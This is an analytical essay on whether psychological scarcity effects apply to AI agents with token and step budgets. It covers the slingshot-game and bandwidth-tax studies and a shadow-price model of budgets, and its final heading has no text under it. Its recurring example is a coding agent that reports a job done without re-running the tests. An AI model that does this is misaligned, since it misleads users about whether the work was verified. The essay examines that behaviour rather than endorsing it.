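# Whether human scarcity effects transfer to artificial agents

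## Scarcity in people and budgets in AI agents

Scarcity theory, which comes from psychology and behavioural economics, aims to explain how having too little of something changes the way people think and act. For example, a tenant who is short of this month's rent may take a payday loan and overlook the interest rate. Similarly, a coding agent close to its token limit may fix a bug and report the job done without re-running the tests. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many turns by calling tools, such as a program that runs commands, and reading the results. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and writes and that providers use to meter usage.

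The tenant and the agent both face scarcity because each has less of a resource than its aims require, so using it for one thing means giving up another. Each also neglects something important. Whether the two omissions are related or only similar depends on what caused the agent's.

### From shortage to poor decisions

The theory grew out of a resemblance between lacking time and lacking money. In *Scarcity* (2013), the economist Mullainathan and the psychologist Shafir compared Mullainathan's overcommitted working life with the finances of Shawn, an office manager in Cleveland. Mullainathan was missing deadlines and still agreeing to new projects. Shawn was late on his bills, had bounced a cheque because he forgot a $22 purchase, and had bought a Blu-ray player on credit with the first payment six months off. Missed deadlines resembled overdue bills, and double-booked meetings resembled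 bounced cheques. Mullainathan and Shafir proposed that one condition, "having less than you feel you need", caused both men's problems.

The tenant's case illustrates their explanation. She can't stop thinking about the rent she lacks, so she focuses on raising the money by Friday and overlooks other things, including the loan's interest rate and next month's rent. The worry also takes up mental capacity, which makes her worse at reasoning and resisting temptation even when money is not at issue. When the loan falls due, she is shorter of money than before, and the cycle repeats.

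This chain combines two separate claims. The first, tunneling, is that scarcity draws attention to managing the scarce resource and away from other useful information. The second, the bandwidth tax, is that preoccupation with scarcity uses up mental capacity and so impairs reasoning and self-control on other matters. Either effect can lead the tenant to take the same bad loan. If she is tunneling, she never looks at the interest rate, though she could work out the cost in a minute if she did. If preoccupation has reduced her mental capacity, she may well read the rate but fail to work out the cost.

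Tunneling can also help. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) lists reported benefits that include better memory for prices and less susceptibility to how a choice is worded, but it traces the direct evidence for the full effect, focus and neglect together, mainly to a single 2012 paper. The bandwidth tax has no such upside. Testing for tunneling requires information that lies outside the shortage and would have helped, while testing for a bandwidth tax requires a task unrelated to the shortage.

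Mullainathan and Shafir describe a test of the latter kind, which they ran with their student Jiaying Zhao in a New Jersey shopping mall. They asked shoppers to imagine a car repair, with insurance covering half, and to say how they would decide whether to pay for it. The shoppers then worked on Raven's matrices, abstract puzzles used to measure reasoning. When the repair cost $300, richer and poorer shoppers scored about the same. When it cost $3,000, the poorer shoppers did worse by the equivalent of 13 to 14 IQ points, and the richer ones did not. That is a very large effect for a hypothetical question, and later attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Mullainathan and Shafir liken the mechanism to a laptop that slows down because background programs are using part of its processor, even though the processor itself works as well as before.

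*The Psychological Lives of the Poor* (Schilbach, Schofield and Mullainathan, 2016) defines bandwidth as the basic mental capacities that people rely on in all parts of life. Besides preoccupation, it lists malnutrition, alcohol and lack of sleep, all common in poverty, as factors that may reduce bandwidth. A poor person's low test score could therefore come from worry, hunger or lack of sleep.

People can also feel short of a resource without having less of it. In *Consequences of scarcity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this feeling without changing their participants' actual resources. They had half of a group of Chinese college students memorise words related to scarcity and recall a time when they had badly lacked money, while the other half memorised neutral words and described an ordinary evening. The first group then lost more time when switching between two tasks. The experiment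 was small, with 34 people in each group, but it separates the perception of a shortage from an actual shortage as a possible cause. This distinction matters for agents because a developer can impose a limit on an agent without telling it, or announce a limit without enforcing it.

### How an agent runs

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a basic cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it carries out each tool call and adds the output to the conversation.

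Anthropic works through an example in which a user wants failing tests fixed. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the source and test files. On the third, it edits the source file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then writes a closing message, and the run ends because that message contains no tool call. The agent in the opening example skipped the step of rerunning the tests.

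Four constraints bear on a run like this.

| Constraint | What it limits | Who sets it | What happens at the limit | Does the model's input show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Tokens the agent may use before its run ends | The developer who deploys the agent | The run stops, if software enforces the budget | Only if the developer discloses it |
| Step budget | Actions or turns the agent may take | The developer who deploys the agent | The run stops, sometimes with no final answer | Only if the developer discloses it |
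| Context window | Text the model can take into account at once | The company that makes the model | The provider rejects the request or output breaks off, unless software shortens the conversation first | On a few models |
| Computation per token | Work the model does for each token | The company that makes the model, through its design | It does not run out | No |

A developer can enforce a token budget by ending the run at the limit, or disclose it by telling the agent that the limit exists, and can do either without the other. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate stopping conditions for total tokens, output tokens and turns. The surrounding software keeps these counts, so the limits work whether or not the model's input mentions them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that discloses the budget to the model. The developer chooses a figure that covers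 the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and output, and the model receives a running countdown, which it is supposed to use to prioritise its work and finish gracefully. The figure is advisory. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, states in its reference pages that the budget "does not enforce a hard cap".

Step budgets are blunter because they stop a run after a set number of turns, even if the task is unfinished. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the model edited anything. Anthropic advises developers to allow an extra turn for the closing message, since otherwise the run ends with an error and no final response. Developers can also cap how much money a run spends.

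A context window limits how long a conversation can get, whereas a token budget can cover everything the model processes across requests. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input on each turn contains all of the earlier conversation plus whatever is new. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the window has to hold 20,000 after ten turns. A meter that adds up every request would show 110,000, because the model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and so on up to 20,000. An agent can therefore use up a token budget with its window almost empty, and it can also fill its window in a single turn by opening a very large file.

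Recent Claude models have a context window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. If the input alone is too long, the provider's software returns an error. If the window fills while the model is writing, the output stops. Developers usually act before either happens. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, and context editing deletes old tool results. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced context editing along with a memory tool, which lets the model save notes to files outside the window and read them in a later session. In Anthropic's own 100-turn web search test, context editing cut agents' token use by 84% and let them finish runs that would otherwise have failed for lack of room.

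Very few models receive a count of the tokens left in their context window. Anthropic lists only two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their input includes the size of the window at the start and the tokens used and remaining after each tool call, for example 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining. Newer Claude models don't receive this information, so a developer who wants them to work within a token budget has to supply one.

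Computation per token is a different kind of constraint because use doesn't deplete it. In the usual design of a language model, every token passes through the same stack of layers, so the model does roughly the same amount of work on a token in a greeting as on one in a proof, although the work of looking back over earlier text grows as the text gets longer. A model gets more inference compute (the computation a trained model uses to produce output) mainly by writing more tokens, so a tight token budget also limits how much the agent can reason.

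### What it means for an effect to transfer

The claim that scarcity effects transfer from people to agents could mean three things. The weakest version is that agents behave the same way when they run short, skipping checks as people overlook interest rates. A stronger version is that something in the agent serves the same function as a link in the human chain but has a different cause. For example, a countdown in the model's input might make its output focus more on the budget, much as worry makes the tenant think about the rent, but without any worry. The strongest version is that the mechanism is the same. For the bandwidth tax, the agent would need a limited capacity that the shortage itself occupies, leaving less for other work.

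Researchers asked this question about people before anyone asked it about machines. In the working paper *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan compare a busy academic with a payday borrower and claim that the same mechanism affects both, that they are "bound not by mere analogy, but in fact by a shared psychology". They also concede that their laboratory results might only resemble what happens outside the laboratory and have a different cause.

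Part of the difficulty is that a shortage leaves less room for error and may also shift attention. A $20 mistake takes 20% of a $100 budget but only 0.2% of a $10,000 one. This smaller margin for error is a structural effect, a change in behaviour that comes from the choices a small budget leaves open and not from a change in thinking. A shift of attention would be a mindset effect, a change in how someone approaches the same task because of the experience of scarcity.

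Shah and colleagues used a memory game to try to separate the effect of a smaller budget from that of misplaced attention. Players studied two grids of pictures for fifteen seconds and then had to say where a given picture had been in each. In some rounds they had one guess per grid. In others they had one guess for one grid and three for the other, which can only make the round easier. But players scored lower in the easier rounds, about 140 points against 150, and lost most of those points on the grid with three guesses. Misplaced attention can explain the lower scores, but a smaller budget cannot, because players had more guesses in those rounds. The result comes from 33 people and only just reaches statistical significance.

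The structural explanation is stronger for a better-known experiment. Players fired blueberries at targets with a slingshot, and "poor" players had three shots per level while "rich" players had fifteen. Players who ran out could borrow more shots, but each one took two from their overall budget. Poor players borrowed 24% of their budget and rich players 2%, which the original researchers took as a sign that scarcity leads people to neglect the downside of borrowing. But Pesch and colleagues reanalysed the data and counted how often each group had to decide whether to borrow. Poor players faced that decision on 45% of levels and rich players on 2%, since a player with three shots for seven targets will often run out, whatever they are attending to. When the decision did arise, poor players were if anything more likely than rich players to decline.

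The cause matters when trying to predict or change the behaviour. A review by van der Veer, Madern and van Lenthe (2024), *Tunneling, cognitive load and time orientation and their relations with dietary behavior*, includes a field experiment in Mexico City in which researchers prompted shoppers to think about money worries. The shoppers became less willing to pay for a healthier packaged bread, which looks like tunneling on price, but they could recall the nutritional information as well as before. Someone who saw only the purchases might have recommended bigger nutrition labels, which would probably have done little because the shoppers already remembered the information.

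The coding agent's skipped test has at least as many possible explanations. Perhaps the agent had enough tokens left for a test run or a final report but not both, in which case a slightly larger budget solves the problem. Perhaps it had enough for both, but the model wrapped up early because the countdown in its input was getting low. In that case, displaying a higher number might get it to run the test even if the real limit didn't change. Or compaction may have produced a summary that left out the user's instruction to run the tests, and someone has to repeat it. Someone reasoning by analogy with the tenant would say that the agent is tunneling and would remind it of the test. A reminder is the right remedy for the lost instruction and might help with the countdown, but it doesn't help if there are too few tokens. They would also expect the bandwidth tax to worsen the agent's answers on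 an unrelated puzzle, but none of these three causes gives any reason to expect that.

The two cases also differ in other ways. The tenant knows that she is short, whereas an agent may run under a limit that appears nowhere in its input. Unlike her, an agent does not need food or sleep. An agent's budget can also be reset. In Docker's agent software, a new session begins with a fresh budget, and restarting the server resets the counters to zero even when the agent resumes a stored conversation.

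## How well the human evidence holds up

Most of the direct evidence for tunneling comes from one slingshot game. Researchers have replicated its main results with about a thousand players, but they disagree about whether those results involve attention. The evidence for a bandwidth tax is mixed and comes from a wider range of people, including shoppers, farmers, debtors and factory workers.

### The slingshot game

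Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published the game, "Angry Blueberries", in 2012 as one of five experiments. Each level had seven targets. Players scored a point for each target they hit and three extra for clearing the level, and every point improved their chance of winning a raffle. The researchers assigned players at random to be "poor" or "rich". Poor players had 30 shots for the whole game, or three per level, and rich players had 150, or fifteen per level. After firing one shot on a level, players could move to the next and save whatever they had left. The levels continued until players ran out of shots.

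Only some players could borrow shots, and they had to repay two for each one they borrowed, which is 100% interest. The others went straight to the next level when they had used up their allotment.

Poor players took longer to aim, typically waiting about 3.2 seconds before the first shot of a level, compared with 2.3 for rich players (converted from the researchers' logarithmic scale). Among players who couldn't borrow, the poor also earned more points per shot, 2.31 against 1.67. Being able to borrow lowered poor players' average to 1.77, while rich players scored about the same with or without it. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity had made poor players concentrate on the current level, which helped them shoot well but also led them to neglect later levels and borrow too much.

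The original slingshot game had only 68 players. *An exercise in self-replication* (Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2019) reran all five original experiments online, with 974 players in the slingshot game after exclusions. Poor players again aimed for longer than rich players, earned more per shot (2.42 against 1.91) and borrowed a larger share of their budget (20% against 3%). Across the five experiments, nine of the 13 original analyses replicated, two showed much weaker effects in the same direction, and two failed to replicate.

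The results that replicated are mostly about players' behavior, while the weaker ones are mostly about its causes. In the original game, poor players who spent longer aiming also borrowed more, which fits the idea that concentrating on one level causes neglect of the next. In the rerun, that correlation was close to zero (−0.007). Another experiment used a trivia game in which some players could preview the next question, which would help them decide when to move on. Rich players originally did better with previews and poor players did not, apparently because they were too absorbed in the current question. In the rerun, which had 972 players instead of 137, previews made no significant difference to either group. Shah and colleagues themselves call the evidence for neglect weaker and say it needs further testing.

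### What the rules of the game explain

In their 2026 reanalysis, tho Pesch and colleagues accept that poor and rich players behaved differently. They argue that the rules would have produced most of the differences whatever the players were attending to. These are the average scores of players in the original experiment who could not borrow:

| | Poor players | Rich players |
|---|---|---|
| Points per shot, whole game | 2.31 | 1.67 |
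| Points on the first shot of a level | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Points on the second shot | 1.93 | 1.77 |
| Points on the third shot | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| Shots used per level | 2.51 | 5.67 |

Poor players did not score significantly more on any of the three shots that both groups could take. They did better over the whole game because they had to stop after three. Each shot on a level tends to earn less than the one before, since fewer targets remain. Across all players, the first shot earned an average of 2.81 points and the third 1.80. The fifteenth, which only rich players could take, averaged 0.69.

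A rich player who earned the averages in the table but moved on after three shots would score about 2.14 points per shot, against 2.22 for a poor player who did the same. The gap of 0.64 points over the whole game shrinks to 0.08. The best strategy for everyone was to fire once and move on, because there was always another level with seven fresh targets. Neither group did this consistently, but poor players came closer because they had fewer shots to waste.

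The original experiment was too small to show that the two groups were equally accurate. The 2019 dataset is large enough, and in it tho Pesch and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy on the first three shots.

Poor players spent a second longer aiming but didn't earn more points by doing so, so the extra time could reflect hesitation as easily as focus. Rich players may also have aimed faster because they became bored. Shah and colleagues originally ruled this out because the difference in aiming time appeared on the first shot, before anyone could lose interest. In their larger rerun, the typical times on that shot were about 3.4 and 3.2 seconds, and the difference was not significant.

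The borrowing result depends on how often players had the chance to borrow, which was on 45% of levels for poor players and 2% for rich ones. If both groups had taken every chance, poor players would have borrowed on 45 levels in 100 and rich players on 2, a more than twentyfold difference with no difference in attention. In the actual game, rich players did take every chance, but poor players took only 69% of theirs, or about 31 levels in 100. Poor players therefore borrowed less often than they would have if they had behaved like rich players.

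Measuring borrowing as a share of each player's budget, as the researchers did, also enlarges the gap between poor and rich players. One shot is 3.3% of a 30-shot budget but only 0.7% of a 150-shot budget. In the slingshot game, poor players borrowed 24% of their budget, or about seven shots, and rich players borrowed 2%, or about three. In Science News' *Too little money, too much borrowing*, the economist Nathan Berg objected that rich players had borrowed more than poor players in absolute terms. He was wrong about the slingshot game but right about one of the trivia games, in which rich players borrowed about 80 seconds (8% of 1,000) and poor players about 66 (22% of 300).

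This also explains why the option to borrow hurt poor players more. Borrowing hurt players in both groups, and those who borrowed more often earned fewer points per shot, but poor players had many more opportunities to borrow. Pesch and colleagues found the same pattern in two of the trivia experiments. They could not check a third because its data did not include the time of each correct answer.

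### Giving both groups the same choice

The comparison of 69% with 100% may be biased because only 40% of rich players ever faced the choice to borrow, compared with 90% of poor players. The rich players who did may have been unusual, perhaps the most determined to clear every level. The difference between 69% and 100% also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

tho Pesch and colleagues therefore ran a new version with 174 players, in which everyone faced the same choice equally often. Each player had a separate field of pineapples that counted towards the final score, and a drought had a 50% chance of destroying it. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure some of the pineapples. The price and the number of points covered both depended on the player's budget. Eight of the policies were worth buying on average, and two cost more than they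 were likely to return.

Buying insurance means giving up something now for a benefit later, so if scarcity makes people neglect the future, poor players should have bought fewer of the good policies. They bought 4.74 of the eight on average, and rich players bought 4.92. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than about 0.37 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Poor players were also less likely to buy the two bad policies. The new version reproduced the original differences in aiming time and points per shot, so the players' budgets were affecting their behaviour.

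This is good evidence against a large neglect effect in this kind of game, but the study has limits. The players were volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and running short of blueberries in a game has little in common with years of poverty. The researchers planned for 200 players but ended up with 174. They also replaced their preregistered statistical model with the original study's method, because the preregistered model would have given more weight to players who used fewer shots per level. The software kept no details about people who quit, so the researchers cannot check whether more poor or more rich players dropped out.

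### A changed mindset or a changed task

A diner with $15 to spend has to add up the prices, while one with $150 can ignore them. If the first diner looks at the prices more, that is a structural effect, because the smaller budget has changed what the diner needs to do. Shah and colleagues claimed in 2012 that their players showed a mindset effect, but Pesch and colleagues argue that the experiments show only structural effects.

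The two groups of researchers also disagree about what an eye-tracking study shows. Tomm and Zhao (2016) asked people to order from a menu and gave some of them a small budget. Those with less to spend looked at the prices for a larger share of the time and at information about a discount for a smaller share. Shah and colleagues cite this as more direct evidence of neglect than their own experiments provide. But tho Pesch and colleagues point out that people with small budgets were just as likely as the others to ask for the discount and to report having seen it.

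Other evidence for a scarcity mindset is limited. The memory game in which players did worse after getting extra guesses suggests misplaced attention, but it had only 33 players. A study of people around payday found that those about to be paid, who presumably had the least money, were more likely to notice something unexpected, such as a gorilla walking through a video. If scarcity narrowed attention in general, they should have been less likely to notice it.

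Tunneling is also hard to test because nobody has clearly defined what lies outside the tunnel. Shah and colleagues originally described it as a shift of attention towards today's expenses and away from the future. Other researchers describe it as a focus on issues related to poverty, which should put the cost of a loan inside the tunnel. A supporter could reply to the insurance experiment by saying that insurance was inside the tunnel too. But if researchers can decide what was inside the tunnel after seeing the results, they can explain any good decision by focus and any bad one by neglect, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

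An experiment on AI agents could easily repeat the problem with the slingshot game. Suppose a researcher gives some coding agents 20,000 tokens and others 200,000, and finds that agents with the smaller budget more often report a job done without rerunning the tests. Those agents will also have faced the choice between testing and reporting far more often, so the count doesn't show whether a small budget changes how an agent makes that choice. To find that out, the researcher would have to compare the agents only at points where both kinds had enough tokens left to rerun the tests, had done the same work, and had the same amount left to do.

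### Evidence for a bandwidth tax

*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) reported four experiments, including the shopping-mall experiment with the car repair. About 100 shoppers took part in each of the three main experiments. The researchers divided them at the median income, adjusted for household size, and gave them money problems that were either cheap or expensive. The repair cost $150 or $1,500, the same amounts left to pay in Mullainathan and Shafir's later account after insurance covers half. Besides the abstract puzzles, shoppers did a test of cognitive control, in which they had to press a key on the side opposite to their first impulse.

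In all three experiments, poorer shoppers scored lower on both tests after the expensive problems. This difference did not appear when the researchers used the same numbers in problems unrelated to money, which suggests that large numbers alone did not cause it. The effect remained when people were paid 25 cents for each correct answer, and poorer shoppers earned 18% less. It also remained when people finished the money problem before starting the tests.

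The statistics are the weak point. The main comparison is whether the expensive problem hurt poorer shoppers more than richer ones. On the abstract puzzles, the p-values for that comparison were 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, each just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the effect were as large as 13 IQ points, at least one of the experiments would probably have given a clearer answer. The results for cognitive control were somewhat stronger. Wicherts and Scholten objected in 2013 that the effect depended on dividing shoppers into rich and poor instead of using their actual incomes. According to Jason Collins's notes on scarcity, Mani and colleagues recovered the effect by pooling three experiments, but Collins thinks there are still doubts about how robust it is.

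Mani and colleagues have stronger evidence from 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, who receive most of their income once a year. They tested the same farmers before and after harvest. Before harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings and 99% had loans, compared with 4% and 13% afterwards. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten abstract puzzles before harvest and 5.45 after it. After harvest, they also completed a test of cognitive control in 131 seconds instead of 146 and made fewer errors.

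Many things change at harvest besides money, but the researchers could test several of them. Sugar mills stagger the harvest over three to five months, so in any given month some farmers had harvested and others had not, which helps separate the effect of money from that of the season. The researchers first tested 316 farmers after the harvest but before the mill had paid them. These farmers had finished their hard work and knew the size of their crop, yet their scores rose once they had the money. Farmers could also have improved through practice, so the researchers tested another 100 only after harvest. This group did about as well as those taking the tests a second time, except that practice may have reduced errors on the test of cognitive control. In a pilot study, farmers spent about the same on food before and after harvest, and accounting for signs of stress such as blood pressure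 did not remove the effect.

The farmers' scores are therefore some of the best evidence that a shortage of money can impair thinking about other things, but the study does not show that preoccupation is the cause. Mani and colleagues consider preoccupation the most convincing explanation, partly because it fits the borrowing experiments, but those experiments now have a simpler explanation.

A similar study in the United States found no such effect. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income households to be surveyed shortly before or after payday, and the two groups did about equally well on cognitive tests. This does not necessarily contradict the results from India, because waiting a few more days for a regular wage is a much milder hardship than waiting for a year's income. But it makes it unlikely that every ordinary shortage of cash noticeably impairs thinking.

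People who had not yet been paid showed a stronger preference for money now over more money later. Scarcity theory would explain this by reduced mental capacity. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports that studies of this kind found no significant sign of reduced capacity, and that the researchers who ran them suggested people were adapting to having less cash. This looks like another case where scarcity changed the task, since someone with a bill due on Thursday has a good reason to prefer money on Wednesday.

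Two later field studies changed people's finances more directly. In *Reducing debt improves psychological functioning and changes decision-making in the poor*, Ong, Theseira and Ng (2019) studied a charity programme in Singapore that paid off poor families' long-standing debts. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the relief was unexpected and worth several months of household income. After the relief, participants did better than before on a task that requires focusing on a central symbol and ignoring distracting ones around it. They were also less inclined to choose smaller, earlier rewards over larger, later ones. Among the 196 participants, the share with signs of an anxiety disorder fell from 78% to 53%, according to The Edge Singapore.

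Ong and colleagues propose that people keep a separate mental account for each debt, and that every open account takes up some mental capacity. This is plausible, but according to Huang and Zhu, the evidence linking better attention to the change in people's choices is weak. The large fall in anxiety is another possible cause.

Kaur, Mullainathan, Oh and Schilbach varied when piece-rate factory workers in India received their wages (*Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*). Workers who got a large payment early used it to pay off debts and buy essentials. They then produced several per cent more than workers who were still waiting, and made fewer careless mistakes, with most of the gain among the poorer workers. This is close to what the bandwidth tax predicts, because the work itself had nothing to do with managing money. Output at work is also better evidence than a puzzle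 score of whether the effect matters in daily life. The experiment does not separate preoccupation from other consequences of money trouble, such as low mood or poor sleep.

Huang and Zhu cite a broad review that found only weak support for the idea that scarcity leads to bad decisions by reducing mental bandwidth. Their own survey of 468 people in rural China adds little support. People who felt shorter of money also rated themselves as worse at planning, which fits the theory. But people who rated themselves as worse planners were more willing to take risks, whereas the theory predicts more caution. The survey cannot establish cause and effect, and its measure of scarcity includes worrying about money and ignoring future expenses. Some of the link with poor planning may therefore come from asking similar questions twice.

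### The wider replication record

Researchers have also repeated many smaller studies, most of which made people think about scarcity without changing how much they had. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2021) reports replications of 20 of them, chosen from papers that cited an influential early publication. The topics ranged from sharing resources to materialism and sensitivity to pain. Some results replicated strongly, and others clearly failed to replicate. The researchers gave no overall success rate because the studies had too little in common.

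FORRT, which keeps a public catalogue of replications, lists several of the outcomes. A study of how feeling short of money affects borrowing replicated, although the effect was small. A study of whether reminders of scarcity make people more selfish had a mixed result, with no overall effect of the reminders. A third study claimed that scarcity has a benefit, making people less susceptible to how a choice is worded. This finding failed to replicate in the 2021 audit but succeeded in a different replication published in 2023.

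After reading the audit, Collins wrote in *Replicating scarcity* that it was "definitely time to retire" the story of the car repair and the lost IQ points. He did not think researchers should abandon scarcity altogether, since some results had held up and the audit covered only laboratory studies. In his view, the word "scarcity" covers several phenomena that need separate tests.

Shah, Zhao, Mullainathan and Shafir replied in 2023 with *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit*. There is good reason not to apply the audit to the whole theory, since whether a reminder of scarcity makes people more materialistic has little bearing on whether Indian farmers think less clearly before harvest. But the audit weakens the evidence from studies that rely on reminders, including small ones such as Huang and colleagues' experiment on switching between tasks.

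The best-known failure to replicate concerns mental fatigue. In the first of the 2012 experiments, 56 people guessed letters in word puzzles and then took a test of attention and cognitive control. The "poor" players, who had fewer guesses, did worse on the test than the "rich" ones, with 45 correct answers against 53. Shah and colleagues inferred that scarcity had made the poor players concentrate harder and tire themselves out. An independent team could not reproduce the result, and when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 997 people, the poor players did slightly better, with 44 correct answers against 42. They suggest that the rich players may have been more tired because they had made many more guesses and finished more puzzles. If so, the amount of work each budget allowed had more effect than any scarcity mindset.

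### What is left to transfer

The best-supported finding is that small budgets change behaviour. People with less run out sooner, face costly borrowing more often and spend longer on each decision. Most of these effects follow from the size of the budget, so they could apply to an AI agent even if nothing in it resembles human psychology.

It is less certain that a shortage makes people think worse about unrelated things. The studies of farmers and factory workers suggest that it can when the shortage is serious and the money is real, while the payday study suggests that milder shortages have little or no effect. Nobody has shown convincingly that preoccupation causes the impairment. An agent with a low token budget has no debts to worry about, so we would need a separate reason to expect the budget to impair its other work.

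Very little evidence supports the claims that scarcity makes people overlook useful information and that managing a small budget leaves them mentally tired afterwards. The first of these effects is the one that most resembles an agent skipping its tests. Evidence that agents show either effect would have to come from studies of agents.

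## What a tight budget does to any agent

Some effects of scarcity need no psychology, because they follow from having to divide a limited amount among competing uses. Suppose a coding agent has B tokens for reading files, editing code, running tests and writing a report. Let xᵢ be the number of tokens it spends on use i, and uᵢ(xᵢ) the value of what it gets for them. The agent's problem is to

maximise Σ uᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B.

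Nothing here refers to worry or attention, so any change that comes from lowering B is a structural effect.

### The shadow price of a token

Assume that returns diminish, so that each further token on a given use adds less than the one before. If one more token of reading would add more than the last token of testing did, the agent can do better by moving a token from testing to reading. It has the best allocation only when no such move helps. The method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to maximise something under a constraint, gives the same answer. It starts from

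L = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(Σ xᵢ − B)

and sets the derivative with respect to each xᵢ to zero. The result is

uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every use that receives any tokens.

The left side is the marginal value of use i, or what one more token would add there. The shadow price λ is the value that one more token of budget would add to the agent's objective. At the best allocation, every use that gets tokens has a marginal value of λ, and a use whose first token would add less than λ gets none. The shadow price is zero if the agent has tokens to spare and rises as the budget shrinks.

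The shadow price λ gives a simple rule for side checks, such as re-running the tests after a fix. If a check uses c tokens and adds v to the objective, the agent should run it only if v is greater than λc, which is roughly what those tokens would have added if used elsewhere.

For example, suppose using B tokens on the main task is worth u(B) = 100 ln(1 + B/1000). Differentiating gives a shadow price of 100/(1000 + B). The table applies the rule to a check that uses 200 tokens.

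| Budget | Shadow price per token | Cost of the check | If the check is worth 5 | If the check is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.05 | about 10 | Skip | Skip |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.025 | about 5 | Roughly break even | Skip |
| 9,000 tokens | 0.01 | about 2 | Do | Skip |

The costs are approximate because the price rises slightly as the check uses up tokens. At 1,000 tokens the exact figure is 10.5.

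An agent following this rule runs the check worth 5 when it has 9,000 tokens and skips it when it has 1,000. It values the check equally in both cases, but with the smaller budget, the tokens the check uses are worth more elsewhere. Skipping the check therefore doesn't show that the shortage narrowed the agent's attention. The agent would run a check worth 15 at either budget.

If an agent's objective gives no credit for verifying a fix, the agent will skip verification at any token budget, so scarcity does not explain the omission. Raising the budget therefore helps diagnose why an agent skips tests. If it starts running them when it has more tokens, the tight budget was probably why it skipped them. If it still doesn't, the cause is something else, perhaps what the objective rewards.

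### When it pays to drop a task entirely

The assumption of diminishing returns often fails for reasoning, because half a proof may be worth nothing. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions of different lengths from a small mathematics model. Very short solutions almost always failed. The success rate climbed steeply past a certain length, then levelled off or fell.

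Wan and colleagues represent this with a threshold τ. Spending t tokens on a question is worth nothing if t is below τ, and above it the value is α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)), where α sets how fast the value first rises and β how soon it tails off. The best allocation still requires equal marginal value, but that is no longer enough. Because the tokens below the threshold produce nothing, the agent must also check that the question's total value exceeds its total cost, λt. If it doesn't, the agent should spend nothing on the question, which they call "rational abandonment".

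A modest budget cut can make even a perfect planner ignore a task completely. Suppose a task has τ = 1,000, α = 0.1 and β = 0.002. At a shadow price of 0.01, the best plan is to spend about 1,390 tokens, which yields a value of about 18 and uses tokens worth 14. At a shadow price of 0.02, the best attempt would yield 17 but use about 1,310 tokens, worth 26, so the agent should drop the task and spend nothing on it.

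Wan and colleagues built a system that applies this rule to a batch of questions. A small predictor estimates each question's threshold, and ordinary software then searches for the minimum gain per token at which total token use matches the budget. When tokens were scarce, the system was up to three times as accurate as splitting them equally. The reasoning model only answered each question within the limit the software set, and did none of the rationing.

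### Cut-offs and rationing

A budget can change an agent's behaviour in two ways, each of which leaves different traces. It can end the run, which affects even an agent that has no information about the limit. The agent can also ration, but to do so it must have information about the budget, estimate how much each step will use and achieve, and plan accordingly.

| What a smaller budget affects | Agent that cannot see its limit | Agent that plans well |
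|---|---|---|
| Work done before the limit | Stays the same | Can change from the first step |
| Steps that come last | Go missing, however valuable they are | Go missing only if they are not worth their cost |
| Cheap, valuable checks | Survive only if they come early | Survive |
| Long, difficult tasks | May break off halfway | Do not start if they cannot repay their cost |

A coding agent may skip its final tests because the limit cuts the run short before it reaches them, since tests usually come near the end. It may also be rationing its budget and place little value on tests. A researcher can separate these explanations by changing the order of the steps or the value of each one. Order should matter most in the first case, and value in the second.

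### Resource-rational analysis

The reasoning behind shadow prices, which economists use for money and materials, also applies to thought. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose explaining the human mind as making the best use of limited computational resources. They take the central idea from artificial intelligence, where researchers had already defined a program as "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine. To apply that standard to people, a researcher specifies the problem a person faces and the limits on their time and processing, works out the best strategy within those limits, and compares it with what people do.

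Some apparent mistakes are sensible shortcuts. A shopper who takes the first acceptable jacket may miss a better one, but looking at every jacket in town would take more time than the improvement is worth.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a formula for this trade-off. An agent should choose the computation c that maximises

maxₐ E[u(x) | a, c] − cost(c).

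The first term is the expected value of the action a that looks best to the agent after thinking, where x is the outcome. The second is the cost of that thinking. When many tasks share one token budget, that cost is the number of tokens multiplied by their shadow price. A shortage raises the shadow price, so a person or machine that follows the formula will think less about each decision, use more shortcuts and make more errors.

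This effect resembles the bandwidth tax, but it applies only to tasks that compete for the scarce resource. Solving a puzzle cost the Indian farmers no money, so a higher shadow price of money does not by itself explain their lower scores before harvest.

Resource-rational analysis is a method for building models, and Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's shortcuts to be perfect. The method is also flexible enough to make almost any behaviour look optimal if the researcher can wait to see the behaviour before deciding how much effort thinking takes. AI agents allow a stricter test because the main resource they use, tokens, is easy to count.

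### Whether reasoning models spend tokens this way

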